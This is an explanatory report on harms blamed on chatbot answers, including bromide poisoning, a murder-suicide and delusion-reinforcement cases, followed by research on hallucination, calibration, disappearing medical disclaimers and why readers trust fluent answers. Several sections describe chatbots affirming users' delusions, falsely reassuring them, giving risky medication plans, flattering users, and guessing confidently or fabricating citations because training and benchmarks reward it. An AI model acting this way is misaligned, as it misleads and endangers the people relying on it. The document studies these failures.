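# Harms Attributed to Trusting Chatbot Answers: False Reassurance and Encouraged Violence

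## The cases and how well they are documented

Doctors, relatives, police and plaintiffs have blamed chatbots for poisonings, late treatment, overdoses and killings. A 60-year-old man spent three weeks in hospital with bromide poisoning after using sodium bromide in place of table salt for three months. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger et al., 2025) reports that he had read in an exchange with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, that bromide can replace chloride. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker in the United States, killed his mother, Suzanne Eberson Adams, and then himself. According to press accounts, ChatGPT's answers had affirmed his belief that she was plotting against him and had put drugs into the air vents of his car.

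A laboratory measured the bromide in the first man's body, but nobody has produced his conversation with the chatbot. The press has published quotations from Soelberg's conversations, but they don't show whether he would have killed his mother without those conversations. In most of the known cases, either the conversation is unavailable or its role in the harm is unproven.

### What a chatbot is, and the terms for its failures

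A *chatbot* is a program that answers in conversation using a large language model, which developers train to continue text. The training text is a very large body of writing, split into words and pieces of words. At each point, the model computes a probability for every possible next piece, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the piece that actually came next. When the finished model runs, the software picks a likely next piece, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. *Artificial intelligence in medicine* (2026), a primer for doctors in the *Cleveland Clinic Journal of Medicine*, describes this process as predicting the most probable sequence. Training rewards a match with the training text, so it favors truth only to the extent that the text is true.

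A model at this stage continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers tune it on human ratings. People compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer. Developers usually train a second model to predict those preferences, then adjust the chatbot toward answers that the second model scores highly. This makes the answers more useful and polite, but it also reinforces anything else the raters liked, which can include being agreed with.

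*Confident output* is text worded as settled fact, however likely it is to be correct. A *hallucination* is a plausible, fluent, but false statement that a model produces. *Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. A chatbot that marks 100 answers as 90 percent certain is well calibrated if 90 of them are right and overconfident if only 60 are.

People can be injured by *overreliance*, which means acting on a chatbot's answer when it is wrong, and also by *underreliance*, which means rejecting a correct answer. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) includes the story of a woman in San Francisco whose mother, in Indonesia, had suddenly lost vision. The family thought the cause was fatigue. ChatGPT warned of a hypertensive crisis and a possible stroke, a blood pressure reading bore that out, and the mother went to hospital. OpenAI chose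 the story to promote its product, but it does illustrate the harm that ignoring a correct warning might cause.

*False reassurance* is an answer that leads a person to treat something dangerous as safe. In medicine, it is often *under-triage*, or advising less urgent care than a patient's condition requires. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. A *safeguard* is any training, filtering or monitoring that a developer uses to stop harmful answers or refer users to help. An *attributed harm* is one that somebody blames on a chatbot, whether or not anyone has shown that the chatbot caused it.

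### Four kinds of case

In the simplest cases, someone asks a chatbot whether a plant, substance or symptom is dangerous, and the chatbot falsely reassures them. In others, the person has already decided to do something risky, and the chatbot provides doses or a schedule. The parents of a 31-year-old Seattle woman who died of an epileptic seizure in February 2026 sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's weeks-long plan for reducing her medication.

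Some users bring a false belief to the conversation, and the chatbot responds as if it were true. The AI Incident Database's *Chatbots Allegedly Reinforced Delusional Thinking in Several Reported Users* gathers several of these cases from 2025, including that of Alexander Taylor, whom police reportedly killed after he asked ChatGPT to reconnect him with an AI entity. Other users discuss an attack with a chatbot before carrying it out. In April 2025, the gunman at Florida State University asked ChatGPT about guns, ammunition and timing before his attack.

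The categories overlap. Eugene Torres, in the same database entry, reportedly followed ChatGPT's advice to misuse ketamine while his beliefs were growing stranger, so his case involves both guidance and affirmation. The distinction is still useful because the failures differ. False reassurance is a factual error that a more accurate model would make less often, but an answer about ammunition may already be accurate, in which case improving accuracy would not prevent harm.

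Suicides attributed to chatbots are a large subject of their own. They matter here only where they bear on safeguards or on the law.

### What each grade of evidence can show

A full chat log, which contains the user's prompts, the chatbot's answers and usually the times, establishes what the user asked and what the chatbot produced better than any other source. It cannot show what the user did away from the screen or would have done without the chatbot. Excerpts are much weaker evidence. After 16-year-old Adam Raine killed himself in April 2025, his parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had supplied information about methods and offered to draft a suicide note. OpenAI replied that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. These descriptions could both be true of the same transcript, and a reader who has only one side's excerpts cannot weigh them.

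Court and police records include testimony, charging papers, verdicts and data that investigators take from suspects' devices. They are usually reliable evidence that someone typed a question, and they can also document a person's state of mind. After a man in Readfield, Maine, killed his wife with a fire poker in February 2025, a state forensic psychologist testified that the man had been using ChatGPT for up to 14 hours a day and believed his wife had become part machine. This testimony is good evidence of heavy use and of a delusion, but it does not settle whether the use fed the delusion. A criminal court may never need to decide that, because the chatbot is not on trial. Police allegations and charges also remain accusations until a court rules on them.

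A peer-reviewed case report is a doctor's account of a patient, which other specialists review before a journal prints it. Such a report is strongest on the injury. The bromide patient's level was 1,700 milligrams per liter, more than 200 times the upper reference limit of 7.3, which leaves little doubt that he was poisoned. The evidence about the chatbot is weaker because his doctors, Eichenberger and colleagues, never had the chat log. They inferred from the dates that he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. When they asked version 3.5 what can replace chloride, the answer included bromide, noted that context matters and gave no specific health warning. He could therefore have received a similar answer, but what he asked and what ChatGPT told him remain unknown. The doctors thought the substitution he had read about was probably for some other purpose, such as cleaning.

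Case reports are also useful in psychiatry because a clinician with the medical history can at least address whether a chatbot user's psychosis is new or an existing illness that has become worse. A reporter working from a family's recollections mostly can't do this. Press stories therefore leave the question unclear, as Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) point out in presenting a patient whose psychosis they considered new.

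A *complaint* is the document that opens a lawsuit, and it states allegations, not findings. Lawyers write it to win and choose quotations that help their case. Complaints are still valuable because they often quote logs unpublished elsewhere, and a company that holds the full conversation can expose a false quotation. But a judge deciding whether a suit may go forward generally assumes that the allegations are true, so letting it proceed is not evidence for them. A settlement also leaves the allegations untested. Character.AI, which runs chatbots with fictional personas, and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle several suits over harm to teenagers.

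The last type of evidence, and often the only type available, is personal accounts that users or their families give to journalists or post online. These accounts can establish that a person sincerely blames a chatbot, and can point to a chat log worth looking for. They are poor evidence of a conversation's exact wording, because people reconstruct the conversation after they know how it ended.

These grades have no single ranking, because a chat log is better evidence than a journal article of an answer's wording but worse evidence of how much poison was in somebody's blood. A single case can also mix grades, as in the bromide report, which combines a laboratory finding with a personal account.

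### Why the incident databases do not give rates

Two public collections gather cases like these, and both depend largely on the press. The AI Incident Database, a project of the Responsible AI Collaborative, accepts submissions from anyone and encourages people to send in doubtful cases. Editors accept or reject each submission under rules that they expand as new kinds of case arrive. The site credits its lead editor, Daniel Atherton, with 902 new incidents, and anonymous contributors, who rank second, with a combined 156. The database's contents therefore depend heavily on what one editor has come across. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the database's size in October 2025 as 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports about them.

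The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that collects incidents automatically. It uses a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models sort the AI-related groups into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly have led to harm) and unrelated matter, and a model then writes the title, summary and other details from three leading articles. The OECD acknowledges in its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* that the collection is probably only a subset of actual incidents and hazards, and that it does not independently verify the articles. The monitor adds articles to an event for four days, and later coverage is likely to become a separate entry. A death could therefore receive a second entry if a lawsuit brings it back into the news months later.

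A single database entry can cover several separate cases. The OECD's *ChatGPT Implicated in Multiple Fatal Incidents* combines a student's overdose in California, two poisonings in South Korea and a shooting in Florida. Its machine-written justification discusses only the South Korean deaths and describes the AI's role as "pivotal", though no court had made that judgment. The AI Incident Database's entry on delusions also covers several unconnected people, and is based on four articles, three from the same outlet.

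Details can also change as a case is retold. The AI Incident Database's *ChatGPT Reportedly Suggests Sodium Bromide as Chloride Substitute* is dated August 2025, when the journal article came out, although the man was in hospital in 2024. According to its summary, ChatGPT allegedly suggested bromide to him without safety warnings. The claim about missing warnings comes from the doctors' own test of the chatbot, and nobody knows whether the man's conversation included one.

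Even an accurate list of cases would not measure risk. Abraham and colleagues distinguish three reasons a raw count can rise: more harm per use, more use, and more reporting. These can be separated more easily for self-driving cars, because California requires companies that test them on public roads to report collisions and also has records of the miles driven, so an analyst can calculate collisions per mile. Chatbots have no equivalent system. The European Union requires reports of serious incidents for some AI systems but does not require their publication. California's law for the largest developers covers only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control, so the poisoning of a single user would not qualify.

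As a worked example, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) asked in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm among American users who had raised the subject. The answer depends almost entirely on what one counts.

| Measure, from Mengesha and colleagues | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 |
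| Individual cases left after removing duplicates and general stories | 1 | 3 |
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Individual cases among them | 2 | 6 |
| Estimated conversations in which users sought support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Harmful share of those conversations | 60% | 33% |

The OECD's entries for this problem grew almost tenfold, while individual cases rose from one to three and the estimated rate of bad answers per conversation fell by nearly half. The conversation estimates are rough because they extend OpenAI's figures for its own users and models to every chatbot, and they count bad answers rather than injured people. The paper's simulation gave a 59 percent probability that use was rising while harm per use fell, and a 32 percent probability that there was no clear trend.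 Still, the example shows that entries can rise steeply while a product gets safer per use.

The press also affects which cases become known. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a review of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that relying on press reports favors acute and legally visible events over slow ones such as growing dependency. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a comparison of incidents with corporate disclosures, adds that databases over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies. This bias, along with ChatGPT's popularity, helps explain why ChatGPT appears in so many of the known cases. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI, treats lawsuit filing rates as a product of the legal market as much as of underlying harm. It also predicts that press coverage will decline as chatbots become routine, so a future fall in database entries would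 not show that harm had fallen.

### How many people use chatbots

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 29, 2026) says the company has 1.2 billion weekly users. The recap uses the word "collective", so the figure could cover more than one product, but the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026) that OpenAI had announced the figure for ChatGPT.

The figure usually given for health questions is 40 million people a day, and it is often misreported. OpenAI wrote in January 2026 that more than 40 million people worldwide turned to ChatGPT every day with healthcare questions, and that one in four of its then 800 million regular users did so in a given week. Becker's Hospital Review's *40 million Americans use ChatGPT for healthcare* presented the worldwide total as an American one. The figure also does not describe ChatGPT Health, a separate tab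 where users can upload medical records. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) reported the figure on January 5, three days before Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026) described that tab as a new feature the company was adding.

The 40 million daily users include people with questions about bills and insurance, so fewer must be asking whether something is safe to eat or whether a pain can wait. OpenAI has not published that number. If one in a million of the 40 million got a dangerous answer and acted on it, that would be 40 people a day.

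## How a chatbot states a wrong answer with certainty

### From question to sentence

Nothing in the way a chatbot builds its answer, one likely piece of text after another, makes uncertain content come out in uncertain wording. The model starts from more than the user's question. Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Search Engines*, describe how the software first adds the provider's own instructions and, in recent products, documents from a web search. At each step, the software takes either the most probable next piece or a random draw weighted by the probabilities. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the steps:

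$$p(w_1 w_2 \ldots w_n) = p(w_1) \times p(w_2 \mid w_1) \times \cdots \times p(w_n \mid w_1 \ldots w_{n-1})$$

Each factor is the probability of one word given all the words before it.

Suppose someone asks for the birthday of a little-known researcher, and the answer so far reads "Her birthday is". To use invented numbers, the model might put 97 percent of the probability on the name of a month, because sentences that begin this way nearly always go on to a date. March might get 10 percent, and after "March" the 7th might get 5 percent. The date March 7 then has a probability of 0.10 × 0.05, or half a percent, even though the model was very likely to give some date. The printed sentence shows neither probability, so it looks the same as a birthday that the model had scored at 99 percent.

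Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave July 3, June 15 and January 1. The correct date is in autumn. Anyone who had asked only once would have seen one definite date and no sign that the answer varied.

A high probability is no guarantee either, since a popular misconception can fit the training text very well.

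### Facts that training cannot supply

Kalai and two of the other three authors worked at OpenAI, and their paper is a widely discussed account of why these errors arise and why they last. Its first half concerns the initial training on text. Kalai and colleagues compare writing correct statements with an easier task: sorting a pile of statements, half of them true and half plausible errors, into valid and invalid. Any language model can do the sorting, by accepting the statements to which it gives a high enough probability. A model that sorts badly must therefore also write errors, and the paper proves a relation that is roughly

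$$\text{error rate in writing} \gtrsim 2 \times \text{error rate in sorting}$$

The factor of 2 makes sense for facts that follow no pattern. A model sorting true from false birthdays that appear nowhere in its training text can only guess, so its error rate is near one half, and doubling that gives a rate near one. The exact bound subtracts two terms. One is tiny for birthdays, since each person has 364 wrong dates. The other measures miscalibration, so a model can avoid errors if it is poorly calibrated. For example, a model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, but its probabilities no longer match the text it learned from.

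How often a fact appears in the training text therefore strongly affects whether a model gets it right. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that a model will get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong after this stage of training. Models rarely miss country capitals, which appear constantly. Cleaning up the training text would not solve the problem, because the proof already assumes that the text contains no errors. Adding examples of "I don't know" would not solve it either.

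### Why guessing survives later training

Later training is supposed to remove these errors, but it removes only some. The second half of the argument is that the rest persist because of the tests developers use to compare models. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 60 percent chance of being right, guessing earns 0.6 points on average and abstaining earns 0. Even a guess with a 1 percent chance of being right scores higher on average than abstaining.

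Kalai and colleagues propose that each test question state a confidence threshold *t*, and that the marking subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for an error. A guess with probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only when *p* is above *t*. The same 60 percent guess fares very differently as the threshold rises:

| Threshold *t* | Penalty for an error | Expected score of a 60% guess | Better choice |
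|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Guess |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 | Guess |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3.0 | Abstain |

(The 2025 paper prints the penalty at 0.75 as 2. That is a slip, since its own formula gives 3.)

*Nature* published a revised version of the paper the following spring, titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) examined ten influential tests and found only one that gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even that test might score "I don't know" below an answer containing factual errors.

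On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was right on 20.6 percent and wrong on 76.8 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was right on 16.0 percent, wrong on 20.8 percent, and gave no answer to the rest. Marking by accuracy alone ranks o4-mini first, although it made nearly four times as many errors. The *Nature* paper also reports a test of a simple check on larger models, in which the software generates two answers and abstains if they disagree. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from 28 to 9 percent of questions, but correct answers fell from 71 to 61 percent. A developer that advertises accuracy would therefore have to publish a lower score after adding the check, even though the product had become more reliable.

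### Objections to the incentive argument

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, instead blame confident wrong answers on the architecture of language models. They argue that a model must always continue the text and has no internal way to detect when its output is no longer factual, so no reward can teach it when to stop. They report that an external program prevented all false answers in their tests by checking claims against a structured database and blocking those that failed.

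That result supports using external checks where a suitable database exists, but it does not show that models lack a usable signal of when they are likely to be wrong. A model can also generate "I don't know", and GPT-5-mini gave no answer to 63 percent of the SimpleQA questions. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that the error rate of Google's Gemma 3 27B fell as its internal confidence rose, with a correlation of −0.97 across groups of questions. The model tended to abstain once that confidence fell below about 39 percent, so it could still make many bad guesses above that cutoff.

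Changing the marks may not be enough. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a scoring rule can give a model an incentive to abstain but does not ensure that the model has a good estimate of its chance of being right. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found that small open models responded to the wording of the instruction but not to the threshold it stated. With the threshold at 0.75, adding a line that permitted only an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20 to 91 percent. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but abstention fell by 0.8 points.

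The four larger models in the *Nature* paper abstained more as the threshold rose, so this may be partly a weakness of small models. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored below zero, which is worse than never answering. Neither experiment quite tests the main claim, which is about what developers would build if the popular tests changed.

The evidence that rewards cause the guessing is also incomplete. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, compared open models before and after the later stages of training and found that the rate of fabricated citations rose from 4.8 to 56.7 percent. We would expect such a rise if training rewards answers that look well supported. However, Naboulsi had predicted that the rise would concentrate on questions where fabrication was most tempting, and it didn't. The models might instead supply citations because they have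 learned to follow instructions and someone asked for them. Settling the question would require changing the reward during training, which Naboulsi did not do.

Finally, companies may not want the remedy. Xing, in *Why OpenAI’s solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT*, argues that estimating uncertainty takes much more computation than guessing, and that consumer AI companies have business incentives not to do it. GPT-5-mini is a partial counterexample, since OpenAI released it even though it often abstains and this lowered its accuracy.

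### Measuring confidence, internal and worded

The usual measure of how far stated confidence departs from results is *expected calibration error*. An analyst sorts the answers into groups by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\,\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\,\right|$$

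Here *n*<sub>b</sub> is the number of answers in group *b*, *N* is the total, acc is the share correct and conf is the average confidence. A score of zero means perfect calibration.

The first two rows below use real gaps between stated confidence and accuracy. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) tested a forecasting model that was right 70 percent of the time when its stated confidence was 93 percent, and 44 percent of the time when it was 75 percent. The third row and all the group sizes are invented to complete the example.

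| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Gap | Gap × share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 20 | 14 | 70% | 0.23 | 0.046 |
| 75% | 25 | 11 | 44% | 0.31 | 0.078 |
| 20% | 55 | 11 | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 36 | | | about 0.12 |

The forecasting model's actual calibration error was 0.093, smaller than the gaps of 0.23 and 0.31. Because it is an average, it can hide bad calibration at the highest confidence levels, where a reader is most likely to act on an answer. Calibration error also doesn't measure how often a model is wrong. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* notes that a model that was always wrong and always stated zero confidence would score perfectly.

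An analyst can apply this formula to two kinds of confidence. The first is computed inside the model, and is either the probability the model gives to an answer or an estimate that researchers read out of its internal numbers. The second is stated in the answer, as in "I am 95 percent sure". The model generates that phrase in the same way as the rest of the sentence, and the stated confidence may not match the internal figure. In the forecasting model, an estimate read from the internal numbers had a calibration error of 0.044, less than half that of the stated confidence.

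Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked inside three open models for signals of how accurate an answer was likely to be and how confident the model would say it was. They recorded the models' internal activity on a set of questions and fitted a simple statistical readout to predict how often each answer would be right. In one model, this readout correlated at 0.80 with actual accuracy, even without a question about confidence. A second readout predicted the confidence the model would state. The two readouts were almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity below 0.04, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means none in common. When the researchers used the first readout to adjust the stated confidence, calibration improved four- to sevenfold. The models largely had the information needed for a more honest answer, but their stated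 confidence did not reflect it.

Tuning on human ratings tends to make both kinds of confidence less reliable. On multiple-choice questions, the internal confidence of OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and noticeably worse after it. In the small open models that Moon tested, internal probability exceeded actual accuracy by 9 percentage points more after training on preferences than after the earlier training on example answers. The damage may be easy to correct, because earlier work that Moon cites found that rescaling the probabilities with a single number made such models look calibrated again.

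After tuning, the confidence a chatbot states is often nearly useless as a guide to whether its answer is right. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small tuned models, when simply asked for their confidence as a percentage, give a near-maximum figure more than 90 percent of the time, whether they are right or wrong. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) attributes overconfidence, which is closely related to sycophancy, partly to training that rewards confident answers regardless of correctness. However, a 2023 study found that the stated confidence of tuned models can be better calibrated than their internal probabilities, though still too high.

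Most answers to health questions contain no percentage at all, so the reader has only the tone to go by.

### True statements in the wrong setting

A chatbot can also mislead with a statement that is true, but not in the user's setting. Bromide can replace chloride in some uses, such as cleaning, but the man in the bromide case put it on his food. Calibration doesn't prevent this, because a model could justifiably be 99 percent certain that bromide can replace chloride in some uses.

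A careful pharmacist would ask what the substitute was for. Right-or-wrong tests also discourage asking for clarification, because they give no credit for it. Most questions on these tests don't need clarification either. A typical SimpleQA question is which years a named Mexican politician was vice president, and the answer doesn't depend on who is asking.

Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots, without giving any context, what PGGB stands for. One possible answer is the Production Guild of Great Britain. ChatGPT replied that the letters can mean different things depending on context, then offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude and DeepSeek invented a fund and a shopping term. None of them asked where the user had seen the letters.

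How sure an answer ought to be also depends on the purpose of the question. A guess with a 60 percent chance of being right is fine in a pub quiz but reckless when identifying a mushroom that someone is about to cook. Under the scoring rule, the quiz might call for a threshold of 0.5 and the mushroom for 0.99, at which a wrong answer loses 99 points. People almost never type a threshold into a chatbot, as the *Nature* paper acknowledges, so the model has to infer the stakes from the conversation. If it does not ask about them, it may not have enough information to judge them.

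### The decline of medical disclaimers

A disclaimer could give readers some reason to doubt a confidently worded answer, but chatbots have largely stopped including one. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions from common internet searches to models released between 2022 and 2025, asking each question three times. They counted answers that explicitly said the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. The share of answers with such a disclaimer fell from 26.3 percent for models released in 2022 to 12.4 percent for 2023, 7.5 percent for 2024 and 0.97 percent for 2025. GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3 gave no disclaimers.

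The decline is real, but the 2022 figure is weak because it comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Rates varied widely between companies, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash still included disclaimers in 57 percent of its answers in 2024. The count excludes advice to consult a doctor, so answers counted as having no disclaimer may still have included that advice. The researchers tested the models through the interface for programmers, and the consumer apps may behave differently.

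Sharma and colleagues also tested medical images and report that the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 19.6 to 1.05 percent. The 1.05 percent is hard to reconcile with their own results for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which gave disclaimers on 26 to 69 percent of images, depending on the type. The equally weighted average of their figures for the four 2025 models is about 10 percent.

The distribution across topics is more worrying than the average, because disclaimers were rarest on subjects where a wrong answer can injure someone within hours. Over all years and models, drug questions had the lowest rate, at 2.5 percent, and emergencies the next lowest, at 4.8 percent. GPT-3.5 Turbo attached a disclaimer to 81 percent of its answers on mental health but to only 0.3 percent of those on drug safety and interactions. In the image tests, disclaimers became rarer as diagnostic accuracy rose,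 so users had less warning of the mistakes that more accurate models still made, which could be harmful.

### Error rates in 2026

The *Nature* paper reports SimpleQA results from February 2026 for four leading models of the time, scored with and without a penalty for errors. The rates below are the difference between the two scores.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
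|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | about 97% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | about 86% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | about 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | about 48% |

Gemini 3 Pro answered the most questions correctly and almost never abstained. Claude Opus 4.5 answered the fewest correctly, but when it lacked the right answer, it gave a wrong one only about half the time. These questions are far more obscure than what most people ask, so the figures do not mean a third of everyday answers are wrong.

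The last column shows what some testers call the hallucination rate, which is easy to misread because it covers only the questions a model failed to answer correctly. According to the website Live in the Future, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, got 57 percent of a knowledge test right, a record at the time, and had a hallucination rate of nearly nine in ten. It therefore gave wrong answers to somewhat more than a third of all the questions. All these models date from early 2026 or before, and their successors may do better.

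OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* says that accuracy will never reach 100 percent, however much models improve, because some questions have no available answer. It also says that models can abstain instead. Models still make mistakes about rarely recorded facts and in references to books, articles and court cases. Rarity doesn't easily explain the mistakes in references, because most publications appear in many places in the training text. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is a poor way to store a catalog. Better methods have fixed some other errors. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK" in all ten trials, while the same company's R1, which works through a problem in writing before answering, spelled the word out and counted correctly.

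A user who asks for sources as a precaution may prompt the chatbot to invent them. Naboulsi found that this request raised the rate of fabricated citations in tuned models, and that its effect was 48 percentage points greater in those models than in untuned ones. The study used open models of modest size, so the figure may not apply to the leading chatbots. Web search helps but does not remove the problem. Naboulsi cites a 2025 study in which commercial legal research tools that search a case database still fabricated between 17 and 33 percent of the time.

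No comparable figures exist for poisons or drug doses, but the same reasoning suggests that a chatbot is more likely to be wrong about subjects that few documents cover. Thousands of pages give the maximum dose of a common painkiller, while a regional mushroom or an unusual combination of two drugs may appear in only a handful. A chatbot can sound equally certain about all of them.

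## Why readers believe a fluent answer

People who ask a chatbot a question usually don't know the answer, so they can either check the reply elsewhere or judge it by how it reads. Fluent wording, length, detail, explanations and a friendly tone can all make an answer more believable, and so can a run of earlier answers that seemed correct. These cues are fair guides when a person is answering, because someone who doesn't know a subject usually has trouble talking about it smoothly and at length, but a language model can produce long, fluent answers even when they are wrong.

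Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, distinguish *trust*, an attitude, from *reliance*, an action. A person can doubt an answer and still use it. Some experiments measure how much people believe an answer, and others measure whether they use it.

### Fluent and confident wording

A mechanic who explains a fault clearly has probably seen it before, and one who hesitates may be guessing. A model writes just as fluently about facts that its training text barely covers.

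Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, tested whether lay readers notice when medical answers are inaccurate. They took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer the public, and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answer each one. Four physicians graded the model's answers and put 44 percent in a low-accuracy group. In one experiment, 96 people each rated ten answers without knowing the source. They judged 87 percent of the low-accuracy answers valid, compared with 95 percent of the high-accuracy ones and 81 percent of the doctors' own. Asked to imagine being the patient, they rated their willingness to follow the advice at 3.85 out of 5 for low-accuracy answers and 3.68 for doctors' answers, a difference that could be due to chance. Another 98 people tried to tell the model's answers from the doctors'. They were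 right about half the time, no better than guessing, and were about equally confident whether right or wrong.

Clear writing is a plausible reason readers believed the answers. Readers said they understood even the low-accuracy answers better than the doctors' answers, some of which were hastily written and full of typing errors. The answers averaged 40 to 47 words in all three groups, so length doesn't explain the result.

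However, *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (*NEJM AI*, 2025) defined "low accuracy" broadly. An answer could qualify even if three physicians marked it "maybe" accurate and the fourth marked it accurate. These physicians also knew that a model had written the answers. Six others, who graded without knowing the source, rated the model's answers about as accurate as the doctors'. The study is therefore good evidence that lay readers miss problems that physicians suspect, but weaker evidence that they would follow plainly dangerous advice.

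Readers rely less on an answer when it expresses doubt. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on 4 percent of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68 percent that began "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96 percent that began "I am certain it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgments per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little, but the gap between 4 and 96 is too large to be due to chance. People treat confident wording as a sign that an answer is right. This is reasonable with a careful human adviser, but it can mislead them with a chatbot, because the confidence a chatbot states often doesn't match how likely it is to be right.

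### Length and detail

A person who gives many specifics has usually made some effort and risks being shown wrong about any of them. A model can add another hundred words with almost no extra computation, and each detail it adds is another that may be false.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports the main experiment on length. The researchers showed 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, with a model's answers. Participants used the model's explanation to estimate the probability that each answer was right. The researchers then calculated how often a participant gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. This measure, the *area under the curve*, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgment.

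| Model and type of question | Model's internal confidence | Readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short trivia answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The readers did only slightly better than guessing, although the models' internal probabilities were much more informative. "There's a disconnect between what LLMs know and what people think they know," Steyvers told his employer, UC Irvine (2025).

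In a second experiment, with 179 of the participants, the researchers varied the length of the explanation and how sure it sounded. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. Readers believed long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a nine-word statement that gave only the answer and how sure the model was. Longer explanations did not make readers better at picking out right answers. They scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the nine-word statement.

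Steyvers and colleagues also found that people overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models' internal confidence was low, so the models were right only 50 to 55 percent of the time. A reader who expected better might have been correct about ordinary questions. But the choice of questions does not explain why readers were poor at telling which answers were wrong. When they overruled the model on a multiple-choice question, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model had been right on 39 percent of those same questions.

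### Explanations

A person's reasons are usually at least a rough account of how they reached their conclusion, and a listener can check them for gaps. A model can write a persuasive case for an answer after producing it, whether or not the answer is right.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati gave 125 high school graduates problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough science to follow an explanation, but most could not solve the problems themselves. Each saw eight answers from a model, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each one they judged correctly. Each of five groups saw different material beside the answers. A *reasoning trace* is the working that some models write out before they answer.

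| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| A case for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
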